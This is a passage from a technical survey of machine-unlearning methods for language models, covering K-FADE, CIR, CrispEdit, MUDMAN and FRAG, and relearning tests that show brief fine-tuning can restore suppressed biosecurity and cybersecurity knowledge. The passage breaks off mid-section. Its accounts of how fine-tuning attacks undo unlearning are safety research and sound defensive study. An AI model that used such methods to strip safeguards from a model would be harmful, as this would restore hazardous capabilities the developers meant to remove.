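A forget quality of 0.85 means that a test on 400 questions found no evidence of a difference in one statistic between K-FADE's model and the retain model, not that K-FADE achieved 85% of what retraining would. K-FADE's answers about retained authors matched the references only about half as well as the retain model's, even though McKinney and colleagues had measured curvature on those authors. The utility score barely reflects this loss (0.57 against 0.61). Some of the loss may come from doing all the forgetting in one step, which has to be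 fairly long, because the approximation behind the step gets worse with distance.

The answers about forgotten authors are similarly mixed. When asked to name a geology author born in Karachi, the original model answers "Hina Ameen". The retain model makes up another plausible name, "Raza Ali", and so does the model unlearned with K-FADE, which answers "Adeel Ahmed". But when asked what genre Hina Ameen writes in, the retain model guesses horror, while the K-FADE model garbles the name and then repeats "Hina".

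SOUL's score differs from the perfect forget quality of 1.00 that Jia and colleagues reported for the same method and objective, because they defined the measure differently. Their test compares the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set with those on the retain set and subtracts the p-value from 1, so a higher score means that the model treats the two sets more differently. A model that answers every question about a forgotten author with nonsense can score 1.00 on this measure. It scores close to zero on the original measure, because a model that had never read about the author would invent a sensible answer.

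### K-FAC against diagonal curvature

K-FADE and SOUL differ in their losses and number of steps as well as their curvature estimates, so K-FADE's lead does not by itself show that K-FAC is better than a diagonal estimate. McKinney and colleagues therefore ran K-FADE with different curvature estimates and kept the rest of the method the same. They used Phi-1.5, a small language model, with 20 authors to forget, and took a single step of varying size.

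K-FAC and EK-FAC performed about equally well. For a given change in the retained outputs, both brought the model much closer to the retain model than the diagonal version did. The diagonal version reached a high forget quality only with steps large enough to seriously damage the model's utility. This is the best evidence so far that interactions between weights matter for unlearning in language models. It fits the earlier example with two weights, in which a diagonal method left both weights unchanged even though the right combination of the two affected only the forget set.

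The evidence on WMDP is weaker but consistent. In experiments they describe as preliminary, McKinney and colleagues found that their own version of SOUL lowered MMLU scores much more than RMU or ELM did for the same biosecurity score.

Better curvature estimates take more computation. On TOFU, fitting EK-FAC to the whole retain set took about as long as fine-tuning the model again without the forgotten authors, which would have achieved exact unlearning. K-FAC was faster, as was EK-FAC fitted to part of the retain set, with only a small loss of specificity. SimNPO, which makes ten passes through the forget set, took about as long as EK-FAC with 900 retained examples and slightly longer than K-FAC. After estimating the curvature, a developer can try other step sizes or damping constants, or unlearn another forget set from the same starting weights, with little extra computation.

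K-FADE compares much more favorably with retraining when the knowledge comes from pretraining, because retraining then means repeating the pretraining run. McKinney and colleagues also timed the curvature estimate on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, using eight GPUs, and found that the total time grew roughly in proportion to model size. The exception was computing eigenvectors, which depends on layer width. This step took longer for the 7-billion-weight model than for the 14-billion-weight one, which has more but narrower layers.

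### Fine-tuning brings the knowledge back

To test whether the suppression lasts, McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned Zephyr-7B models for 200 steps with eight passages per step. They used three kinds of text: Wikitext, harmless biology papers from WMDP's retain set, and a small part of the biosecurity forget set. In nearly every case, the model's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions returned almost to its original level.

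The result for the forget set is ambiguous, because the model might have relearned some of the facts. The result for the harmless biology papers is clearer, since 1,600 passages about other subjects could hardly teach a model the answers to hundreds of specialized questions. Even training on Wikitext fully restored the RMU and ELM models. K-FADE held up best against Wikitext, but not against related biology. The most plausible explanation is that the information was still in the weights and a little training made it accessible again, so K-FADE had suppressed the model's outputs without removing the knowledge.

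This also fits K-FADE's objective, which is to make the hazardous text unlikely while changing the model's behavior on retained text as little as possible. The objective doesn't require erasing the knowledge from the weights. K-FADE will block access to a fact rather than erase it if doing so changes the retained outputs less.

A developer who keeps control of the weights can respond by applying the same update again. K-FADE's effect on a model is just a list of changes to its weights, which the developer can store and add to a fine-tuned version:

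new weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

This takes one addition per weight and no new curvature estimate. In the experiments, it lowered the biosecurity score again, even for models fine-tuned directly on the forget set. McKinney and colleagues also tried it with the updates from RMU and ELM, but K-FADE's update worked considerably better. This may be because 200 steps of fine-tuning move the weights only a short way, so the gradient and curvature used to compute the update are still roughly right. If so, the update should work less well after longer training, which they did not test.

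The stored update suits a company that lets customers fine-tune its model through an online service, because the company can add the update to the fine-tuned model before anyone uses it. The company can also add the update after its own further training instead of repeating the unlearning. In both cases, it should test the model again before release, because the update restores only part of the original suppression.

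None of this protects a model whose weights are public. Anyone who downloads it can run the 200 steps of fine-tuning and leave out the update. McKinney and colleagues say that K-FADE is not an effective defense in this situation. Protection from filtering the training data seems to last much longer. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models pretrained without text on dual-use biology resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens.

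### Why a score near chance is a poor target

McKinney and colleagues call driving a model toward random guessing on WMDP "a poor proxy for LLM unlearning quality", and their own results support this. A developer could not choose between RMU, ELM and K-FADE from WMDP scores alone, yet one of them damages programming, another fails on summaries of news about diseases, and the average change in ordinary answers differs between methods by a factor of more than two. The scores also did not reveal that brief fine-tuning would restore the knowledge. McKinney and colleagues want benchmarks to measure specificity more carefully and to include limited fine-tuning attacks.

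Chance may also be the wrong score to aim for. A model trained on ordinary biology but nothing about weapons could still rule out some of the wrong answers to a WMDP question, so its accuracy might be well above 25%. Pushing it lower would damage the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. TOFU avoids this problem by taking its target from a model that was never trained on the authors to be forgotten. Models pretrained on filtered data, like those in *Deep Ignorance*, could provide a similar target for hazardous knowledge, but each model a developer wanted to test would need its own matching model pretrained on filtered data.

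## CIR and CrispEdit: keeping weight updates out of shared directions

Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang have an explanation for why fine-tuning on harmless biology papers could undo most of K-FADE's effect. They argue that unlearning mostly damages representations that hazardous and harmless texts share, and that training on harmless text repairs them. Their method, CIR, removes the shared part of each weight update before applying it. CrispEdit, developed for correcting facts, also filters updates but uses curvature to decide what to block.

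### MUDMAN: avoiding damage instead of repairing it

CIR grew out of a long series of small experiments. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested dozens of unlearning techniques on language models with up to about a billion weights. Almost all the techniques raised the loss on the forget set, but fine-tuning usually brought it straight back down. Unlearning lasted longest with the techniques that disturbed the rest of the model least.

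Many unlearning methods damage a model and then repair it by training on retained text. MUDMAN tries to avoid the damage. For each weight, it compares the gradient of the unlearning loss with the gradient of the ordinary loss on the retain set. It changes the weight only if the two gradients have the same sign, so the change should also improve predictions on retained text. This rule, called Disruption Masking, blocks updates to about half of the weights at any time.

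MUDMAN also trains a copy of the model on the forget set, as an attacker would, and computes the unlearning gradient on that copy. Sondej and colleagues suspect that ordinary unlearning soon deactivates knowledge, so that gradients no longer target it, and that training the copy reactivates it. MUDMAN outperformed TAR, an earlier method that uses such copies, by 40%, although the comparison left out TAR's usual first stage. Most of the improvement came from the masking.

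They had also tried making each unlearning gradient perpendicular to the retain-set gradient. According to *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on the same project, this helped, but not enough. One likely reason is that the retain-set gradient is only one direction among millions or billions, so an update perpendicular to it can still do damage along many others. In the discussion below the report, the researchers called MUDMAN's effect on WMDP accuracy underwhelming and attributed this mainly to its remaining lack of selectivity.

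### Why unlearning one fact disturbs another

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) examines what an unlearning update disturbs. Sondej and Yang calculated how Llama-3.2-1B's weights would change to unlearn that the capital of France is Paris, and compared this update with the updates for other sentences. Its cosine similarity with the update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid" was 84%, where 100% means that two updates point in the same direction. Its similarity with the updates for the Paris fact in other languages was lower, at 54% for German, 16% for Russian and 4% for Portuguese. The update depended more on the sentence's wording than on the fact it stated, so a developer might have to unlearn each fact in several languages, at least in a model this small.

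The form of the update explains the overlap. For a single token, the update to a weight matrix is δaᵀ, the output gradient times the input activation. The cosine similarity of two such updates is

cos(δ₁, δ₂) × cos(a₁, a₂)

If the gradients had a similarity of 0.88 and the activations 0.95, for example, the updates would have a similarity of 0.88 × 0.95 ≈ 0.84. Removing the component that two facts share, from either the gradients or the activations, would reduce this product to zero.

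It also follows that damage should affect whole rows and columns of a weight matrix, and Sondej and Yang observed this. They used a third fact, about Rome, to predict which parts of the Paris update would harm the Madrid fact. When they chose what to block one weight at a time, as MUDMAN had, the harm to the Madrid fact was 33% of the update's effect on a paraphrase of the Paris fact. Blocking whole rows and columns instead reduced this to 5%.

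### How CIR filters an update

One coordinate of an activation usually helps to represent several things, so blocking rows and columns is still crude. CIR removes directions instead:

1. Run the forget set through the model and record the activations entering each feed-forward matrix and the gradients at its output.
2. Find the mean of each collection and its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the recorded vectors vary most.
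3. Remove the mean direction and the first 24 components from each activation, and the mean direction and the first 36 components from each gradient.
4. Multiply the remaining gradient by the remaining activation to get the weight update.

If m is the mean activation scaled to length 1 and p₁ to p₂₄ are the components, the third stage replaces an activation a with

a′ − Σ (a′·pᵢ)pᵢ, where a′ = a − (a·m)m

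CIR repeats the second stage after every pass through the forget set because the components drift as the weights change. Any number of components from 12 to 48 worked about equally well on both sides.

These components resemble the leading eigenvectors of K-FAC's matrices A and G. The bases differ because CIR subtracts the mean, which K-FAC does not, and because CIR uses the gradients of its unlearning loss, while K-FAC takes gradients from tokens that the model itself predicts. CIR does not estimate curvature, since it does not multiply the input-side eigenvalues by the output-side ones. It blocks a direction if either the direction's input pattern or its output pattern is common.

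CIR uses the forget set to find the parts of the model worth protecting. Each sentence in that set states a different hazardous fact, so the sentences mostly share grammar and general biology. Sondej and Yang found that the forget set worked better for finding these parts than other text. A narrower forget set could cause problems, because if every sentence were about the same virus, the virus would become a common direction and CIR would protect what the model knows about it.

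The filter works with any unlearning loss. Losses based on the model's final output stopped the model from stating a hazardous answer, but it could still recognize the answer among multiple-choice options. CIR therefore uses a loss on the model's internal activations. This loss lowers the dot product between each feed-forward block's output on hazardous text and the same block's original output until the two are perpendicular. A second loss keeps the model's activations on retained text close to their original values.

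### CIR on WMDP

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with 112 biosecurity and 165 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. They kept only questions that had short answers and that the model answered correctly more often than chance. For each question, GPT-4.1 wrote simple sentences stating the tested fact, and three of these went into the forget set. Because the forget set states the answers directly, the task is easier than K-FADE's, which used papers and other texts on the topic.

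After unlearning, Sondej and Yang fine-tuned the model for 100 passes on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%. They compared CIR with gradient difference and with Circuit Breakers, a 2024 method that makes a model's activations on harmful text perpendicular to their original values. They stopped CIR once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Under the same limit, neither baseline lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, so they let the baselines raise the loss by 3%.

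CIR reduced post-attack accuracy 80 times as much as the better baseline in biosecurity and 30 times as much in cybersecurity. These ratios are large partly because the baselines produced almost no lasting reduction. Accuracy can fall by at most 75 points before it reaches chance, so the better baseline's lasting reduction in biosecurity must have been less than one point. When CIR ran without training on the retain set, the model still scored 51% in biosecurity and 41% in cybersecurity after the attack, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

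A separate experiment tested the parts of the method. The table shows accuracy on cybersecurity questions after the attack, with the rise in loss limited to 0.5% and no training on the retain set. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers.

| Method | Layers 0–6 | Layers 6–12 | Layers 12–18 | Layers 18–24 | Layers 24–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers loss, no filter | 55.2% | 57.2% | 57.3% | 56.5% | 57.0% |
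| Circuit Breakers loss with CIR's filter | 51.0% | 43.7% | 52.3% | 52.9% | 51.4% |
| CIR's own loss and filter | 47.4% | 37.4% | 44.5% | 48.2% | 41.0% |

The filter improved the result in every group of layers. In layers 6 to 12, it lowered accuracy by 13.5 points with the loss function unchanged, and switching to the new loss lowered it by another 6.3 points. This is the clearest evidence that keeping updates out of shared directions makes unlearning last longer.

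Sondej and Yang also studied when unlearning becomes reversible. In 50 runs with variants of CIR on the cybersecurity questions, they recorded the model's accuracy when the retain-set loss had risen by 0.1%, then continued unlearning. Fine-tuning recovered much of the accuracy lost after that point but never raised it above the recorded level. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error and used only CIR variants in these runs, so it may differ for other methods and models.

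These results are promising, but the tests were small. A fifth of 112 questions is only about 22, so the accuracies are imprecise. Sondej and Yang suspect that some of the accuracy regained after the attack came from guessing. The right answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 cybersecurity questions on which the attack helped, compared with one of the other seven, though seven questions are too few for a reliable comparison. The loss on Wikipedia text could also miss the kind of damage that K-FADE did to a few answers about cell biology.

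The larger obstacle is writing the forget set, the list of facts to remove. CIR takes only about two seconds per biosecurity fact on one GPU, but covering biosecurity and cybersecurity properly would require far more facts than WMDP contains, and the finished list would itself be dangerous to publish.

### CrispEdit: changing facts along flat directions

Model editing changes particular facts in a trained model, such as the name of an officeholder, without retraining it. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, designed their method for this purpose, not for removing hazardous knowledge. CrispEdit trains the model to give the new answers while limiting how much its behavior changes on a sample of ordinary text:

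minimize the loss on the new answers, subject to D ≤ ε

Here D is the average Bregman divergence between the model's old and new outputs on the sample. For one prediction, with old raw outputs z and new ones z′, it equals

ℓ(z′) − ℓ(z) − ∇ℓ(z)·(z′ − z)

where ℓ is the loss. Subtracting the last term removes the slope, so D is flat at the original weights even if training never reached a minimum. For a small weight change d, D is about ½dᵀGd, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix. With cross-entropy loss, D is the KL divergence between the old and new token probabilities, so CrispEdit and K-FADE start from the same limit.

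They enforce it differently. CrispEdit uses K-FAC to rank the directions of each weight matrix by curvature, then closes off the steepest ones that together hold a chosen share of the total, usually 70% or 90%. At every training step, it rewrites the gradient Q in terms of K-FAC's eigenvectors, sets the coefficients of the closed directions to zero and converts the result back:

Q_new = U((UᵀQV) ∘ M)Vᵀ

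The columns of U and V are the eigenvectors of the output-gradient and activation matrices. M contains a 1 for each open direction and a 0 for each closed one, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. Goodfire's edit sorts directions by the same rule but deletes the flat ones, whereas CrispEdit uses them to write new information.

Some earlier editing methods, such as AlphaEdit, protect a model by allowing only weight changes that preserve a layer's outputs on the sample text. Ikram and colleagues prove that all such changes have zero curvature. A rule based on curvature allows more edits, because it also permits changes that can alter a layer's outputs without affecting the model's predictions.

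CrispEdit tested the approximation on a small digit classifier that was retrained to recognize clothing. Protecting the steep directions of the exact Hessian gave the best trade-off between the two tasks. The Gauss-Newton matrix came close, K-FAC and EK-FAC tracked it reasonably well, and protecting activations alone did worse.

In the main experiment, Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. They measured curvature on Wikipedia text and changed one feed-forward matrix in each of five layers. The table gives results for questions from the ZsRE dataset. The second column shows how often the model gave the new answer when the prompt told it to answer a question, and the third shows how often it did so when the prompt contained only the question. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

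| Method | New answer, with instruction | New answer, question alone | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.1% | 2.9% | 69.5% | 69.3% | 73.5% | n/a |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8% | 9.9% | 69.3% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 4m 32s |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 48.1% | 52.7% | 47.7% | 45.5% | 7h 19m |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 57.4% | 69.5% | 67.9% | 76.0% | 4m 6s |

With ordinary fine-tuning, which lacks the filter, the model lost almost a third of its score on arithmetic word problems. It also gave fewer of the new answers than with the filter, partly because it often kept repeating an answer. A more lenient test, which supplies the correct preceding words and the length of the answer, did not reveal these problems, and the model scored 99.1% on it. The damage did not show up on MMLU either.

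A small sample of ordinary text was enough to estimate the curvature. The GSM8K score was 57.5% with 10 passages and 75.0% with 100. Protecting too many directions made the edits less effective. When the protected directions accounted for 99% of the curvature, the model gave only 37.8% of the new answers.

On another dataset, WikiBigEdit, the model edited with CrispEdit gave only 28.4% of the new answers when the prompt was the question alone, compared with 73.9% for AlphaEdit. In the smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, CrispEdit's ZsRE edits lowered the IFEval score from 48.3% to 32.8%. Ikram and colleagues chose the share of protected curvature separately for each dataset, which may make the results look slightly better than they are.

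The February 2026 version of *CrispEdit* left safety applications to future work. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version adds "safety unlearning tasks" to the tests, and its summary for general readers describes a model that learns to abstain from certain questions. Abstaining would suppress the model's output without removing the underlying knowledge.

### The four methods in one basis

K-FAC's eigenvectors let us write Goodfire's edit, K-FADE, CrispEdit and CIR as rules about the same quantities. Let C_ij be a weight matrix's coefficient along the direction that pairs output pattern u_i with input pattern v_j. Let g_ij be the gradient of the forget-set loss along that direction, and let λ_i μ_j be the curvature along it.

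| Method | Change to C_ij |
|---|---|
| Goodfire's edit | −C_ij if λ_i μ_j is low, otherwise none |
| K-FADE | Proportional to g_ij / (λ_i μ_j) |
| CrispEdit | Proportional to g_ij if λ_i μ_j is low, otherwise none |
| CIR | Proportional to g_ij if neither u_i nor v_j is common, otherwise none |

This leaves out damping and treats CIR's components as K-FAC's eigenvectors. It also assumes that CrispEdit follows a forget-set gradient, although it usually trains the model toward a new answer. The next table applies the rules to the four directions from the earlier sections, with a forget-set gradient of 1 along each. Goodfire's edit and CrispEdit both protect the steepest directions that together make up to 60% of the curvature. CIR treats u₁ and v₁ as common.

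| Direction | Curvature | Weight | Goodfire's edit | K-FADE | CrispEdit | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ with v₁ | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| u₁ with v₂ | 2 | 3 | −3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| u₂ with v₁ | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| u₂ with v₂ | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Goodfire's edit would make the same changes whatever the forget set contained. Here, to a first approximation, those changes lower the forget-set loss by 6, which makes the hazardous text more likely. If the gradients had the opposite sign, the same edit would raise the loss by 6.

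The other three all raise the forget-set loss. If we scale their steps to change the retained outputs by the same amount as in the earlier comparison of K-FADE with a plain gradient step, CrispEdit and CIR each raise the loss by 2.5, compared with 2 for the plain step and 3.125 for K-FADE. K-FADE necessarily raises it the most, because McKinney and colleagues derived its step to maximize the increase in forget-set loss for a given change in the retained outputs.

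The comparison measures specificity, but a specific update may not survive later training. Curvature may also help predict durability, because the curvature along a direction in a Fisher matrix is the average squared gradient along it. Later training on text similar to that used to measure the curvature should therefore change the weights most along high-curvature directions and mostly preserve earlier changes along low-curvature ones. This could explain why K-FADE held up better against training on Wikipedia articles than on biology papers, since its biology steps used curvature measured only on Wikipedia. CIR finds its common directions in sentences about biology, so it should avoid more of the directions that training on biology papers changes. This is a guess, because there appears to be no published test of K-FADE and CIR under the same attack.

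All three gradient-based methods use the forget set to determine what to change, and the curvature or the common components to determine what to spare. The edit by Merullo and colleagues has no forget set, so curvature alone determines what it deletes.

Sparing shared directions also limits what these methods can remove. If the hazardous knowledge lay entirely along u₁ with v₁, the direction that ordinary text uses most, CrispEdit and CIR would leave it untouched. K-FADE could still suppress it, but raising the forget-set loss by 1 would change the retained outputs 16 times as much as it would along the flattest direction. Isolated facts about a pathogen may have their own directions, but a filter that protects ordinary programming will probably protect hacking skills too.

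## Relearning tests: how quickly fine-tuning restores unlearned knowledge

When McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on part of the forget set, their scores on WMDP's biosecurity questions returned almost to normal. The information may never have left the weights, or the models may have relearned it from the fine-tuning text. Telling these apart requires fine-tuning on text that doesn't reveal the answers to the test questions. Deeb and Roger (2024) designed such a test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

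### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger define removal with a thought experiment. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949 instead, and the training text gave that year. If an unlearning method removes the fact, the unlearned weights should come out the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. Let Y be the correct answer, w the original weights and U(w) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the fact if

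I(U(w); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If 1948 and 1949 are equally likely beforehand, weights that give the answer away carry one bit of information about it. The definition suits only questions that general knowledge cannot answer. A model that knows what the organization does could rule out the year 1500 without having memorized anything about its founding.

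Nobody can compute this quantity for a large language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it indirectly:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that are of no help in guessing one another.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Split the facts at random into two groups, T and V.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T, then question it about V.

If unlearning only made the model withhold facts of this kind, training on T should end the withholding and restore the answers in V as well, but it cannot restore information that unlearning removed.

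They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. One dataset contained the years of major 20th-century events. Another came from WMDP, after they removed questions that relied on the same piece of information. A third used MMLU, with unrelated subjects in T and V. They tried RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, and set the strength of each so that accuracy on retained questions fell by at most 5% of its original value. The unlearning texts stated the facts in prose, while the test questions were multiple-choice, so suppressing one format would not have been enough to pass.

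The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same training. It was at least 88% for every method on all three datasets. This measure does not correct for guessing. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, and guessing among four options would already give a rate of 36%. Even so, training on other facts would have reversed about four-fifths of the drop from 70% to chance.

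Learning from T cannot explain this. A model cannot infer the year of one event from the year of another, and any general improvement at multiple-choice questions would also raise the original model's score, which is the denominator. Deeb and Roger tested this reasoning using random birth years for invented people. A model that had never seen any of them scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T, little better than guessing.

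Even when RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, the model still recovered most of the years after training on T. The need to preserve other abilities therefore does not explain the recovery either. Deeb and Roger also tested the Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues had unlearned with RMU, and recovered most of its lost accuracy.

To check that the test can detect hidden facts, the researchers built a model that they knew contained such facts. They taught it the invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, although the layers that had learned them were unchanged. Training on T then raised accuracy to 83%.

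The main exception was information that a model had learned through fine-tuning. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning all its layers and then unlearned them, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, though it stayed high for RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes its effects easier to undo. They had only one dataset of this kind, but the result is a reason for caution about TOFU, because models also learn about its fictional authors through fine-tuning. A method that does well on TOFU, as K-FADE did, may do much worse at removing facts learned in pretraining.

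Passing the test does not prove that the knowledge was removed, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model. Fine-tuning on the facts in T would then not restore those in V. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, because training on some exercises helps a model solve others. A model that improved on V might have learned the skill afresh. This is a serious gap for cybersecurity, where much of the danger is skill.

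### Recovery without any forgotten examples

There is usually no retrained version of a pretrained language model to compare against. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller et al., 2025) used image classifiers small enough to retrain. In the main experiment, ResNet-18 was made to forget 500 atypical airplane photographs from CIFAR-10. Ordinary airplanes would not have tested forgetting, because a network recognizes them even if it was never trained on those photographs.

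A network retrained without the 500 photographs classified about half of them correctly. Several unlearning methods reached a similar level, as successful unlearning would. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned every network on only the retain set, which contains none of the 500 photographs. The retrained network's accuracy on those photographs stayed near 50%, while that of many unlearned networks rose to nearly 100%. Because the same fine-tuning did not improve the retrained network, the unlearned networks must have kept information about the photographs.

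Recovery was somewhat weaker after fine-tuning on new photographs than after fine-tuning on photographs from the original training data. TAR, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, added no protection to the networks it was applied to.

### Does distance from the original weights predict resistance?

Some unlearned networks resisted relearning, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that the best predictor of this resistance was the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights. Circuit Breakers and training on random labels moved the weights only a little, and their forgetting did not last. Methods that fine-tuned on the retain set with a penalty on large weights moved them farther, and the resulting networks resisted relearning better.

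Siddiqui and colleagues also mixed the original and unlearned weights in varying proportions. For the fragile methods, the mixed networks worked well, so no barrier of high loss separated the unlearned model from the original. Retraining from scratch and the more resistant methods did produce a barrier.

They then designed methods to increase the distance. One adds random noise of the same size to every weight, then repairs the network by training on the retain set. (Fisher forgetting also adds noise, but less to weights with high curvature.) Another rewards distance directly during training. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. But the networks that resisted best also had the lowest accuracy on new images, so part of their resistance may have come from general damage.

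In August 2026 Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, argued that what matters is which weights move. A large random change takes a model far from its starting point and may simply break it. They propose a score called the forget-retain alignment gap, or FRAG. For the weight W_ij, which connects input j to output i, let f_j be the typical strength of that input on the forget set and r_j its strength on the retain set. The weight's importance to each set is

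forget importance = |W_ij| f_j / r_j

retain importance = |W_ij| r_j / f_j

A small constant in each denominator prevents division by zero. For example, if an input has a strength of 5 on the forget set and 0.5 on the retain set, a weight of 0.2 has a forget importance of 2 and a retain importance of 0.02. FRAG is the cosine similarity between the squared weight changes and the forget importances, minus their cosine similarity with the retain importances. A high score means unlearning mainly changed weights that matter to the forget set and spared those that matter to the retain set.

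A weight's gradient is the output gradient times the input activation. If the input activation is zero on retained text, the gradient is also zero, so fine-tuning on that text cannot reverse a change to the weight. This argument is weaker if an attacker also has some forget-set text, because that text activates the input.

Chen and colleagues compared the two predictors on TOFU, using 30 unlearned versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 or 3 billion weights. They fine-tuned each version on a mixture of forgotten and retained text and measured how much more of the forgotten text became extractable. A good predictor should have a strongly negative rank correlation with this increase. The correlation was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance. Without the models produced by their own unlearning method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

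FRAG is mainly useful for distinguishing methods that prune selected weights from methods that change nearly all of them a little. It is less reliable for comparing methods within the second group. Averaged over the three forget-set sizes, RMU had the highest FRAG score in that group, yet its forgotten text returned the most under this attack. The score would therefore be little help to a developer choosing between RMU and gradient difference.

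Chen and colleagues built on this idea with Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), which deletes weights that are large, important to the forget set and unimportant to the retain set. Like SparseGPT, FRP uses only input activations, but it targets a forget set, which SparseGPT lacks. They tested it on WMDP's cybersecurity questions with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and compared it with RMU and Selective Pruning, an earlier method that deletes whole neurons.

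| Model | Cybersecurity after unlearning | Cybersecurity after fine-tuning on retained text | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3% | 58.1% | 78.8% |
| RMU | 47.9% | 55.2% | 78.2% |
| Selective Pruning | 51.5% | 51.3% | 76.4% |
| FRP | 42.9% | 41.7% | 66.8% |

Fine-tuning did not reverse the unlearning from either pruning method, but FRP cut the MMLU score by 12 points and left cybersecurity accuracy well above chance. The attack in this experiment also used only retained text, the case where the reasoning behind FRAG is strongest.

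### Why training reverses some changes first

CIR protects the directions that many texts share, and its forgetting lasted longer than that of other methods when Sondej and Yang tested it on held-out facts. Xiao, Xu and colleagues offer an explanation in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026). They recorded Llama-3.1-8B's feed-forward activations on the forget set and found their principal components, as CIR also does. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor components accounted for the rest.

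For each component, they measured how far unlearning moved the activations and how much of that movement relearning reversed. Unlearning mainly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change there. It reversed much less of the change along minor components. Using a linear approximation of training, they derived a formula for the share that relearning reverses:

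share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²t)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along the component, t is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a constant. If cσ² is 0.1 for a dominant component and 0.001 for a minor one, 30 steps of fine-tuning would reverse 95% of the change along the dominant component and 3% along the minor one.

The formula assumes that the attacker's text has the same dominant components as the forget set. If it does, the formula supports the earlier guess that later training mostly preserves changes along flat directions. But activation variance covers only the input half of K-FAC's curvature estimate.

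Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) applies this idea by subtracting the mean direction and the leading components from the model's activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that the loss acts mainly on the minor components. CIR filters the gradient in a similar way, and the two can be combined. Xiao and colleagues tested the combinations with Deeb and Roger's method. The table shows accuracy on held-out facts before and after fine-tuning, for models unlearned with the activation-based loss that Sondej and Yang designed for CIR.

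| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biosecurity | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| Loss alone | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| With MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 29.0% → 49.5% |
| With CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

With both filters, accuracy after the attack stayed within about 7 points of chance on all three datasets, and MMLU fell by at most 1.3 points. No method so far has resisted Deeb and Roger's test this strongly with so small a drop in MMLU. Most of the benefit came from CIR, since MCU without CIR made little difference.

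The choice of directions also mattered. When Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of middle-ranking or random directions instead of the dominant ones, cybersecurity accuracy after the attack was about 37%, no better than with CIR alone. The biosecurity results are less stable. Accuracy after the attack was 36.7% when MCU removed two directions, 24.3% with four and 26.4% with eight. Xiao and colleagues used Sondej and Yang's filtering of the WMDP questions, so V probably contained only a few dozen of them, and differences of a few points mean little.

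These results are hard to reconcile with the conclusion Siddiqui and colleagues drew from how far unlearning moves the weights. They expected methods that act on a model's activations, with nothing to push the weights away from their original values, to be easy to reverse. CIR and MCU act on activations and barely raise the loss on ordinary text, yet they resisted relearning well. Xiao and colleagues did not report how far the weights moved, so the two accounts have not been tested directly against each other.

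FRAG and the minor-component account also lead to different choices when an input pattern is strong throughout the forget set and absent from retained text. FRAG changes the weights that respond to this pattern, because harmless fine-tuning will never touch them. MCU avoids the pattern, because it is a dominant component of the forget set. Which choice lasts longer should depend on the attacker's data, since fine-tuning on general text would leave FRAG's change intact, while fine-tuning on hazardous text would quickly reverse it. A developer who publishes a model's weights has to expect fine-tuning on hazardous text.

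### Sharpness-aware unlearning

CIR and MCU choose which directions to change. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, look instead for a place in weight space where small further changes do not restore the knowledge. They treat the attacker as an opponent who may move the weights by any change d up to a length ρ, and solve

minimize over w: [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(w + d) ] + λ ℓ_r(w)

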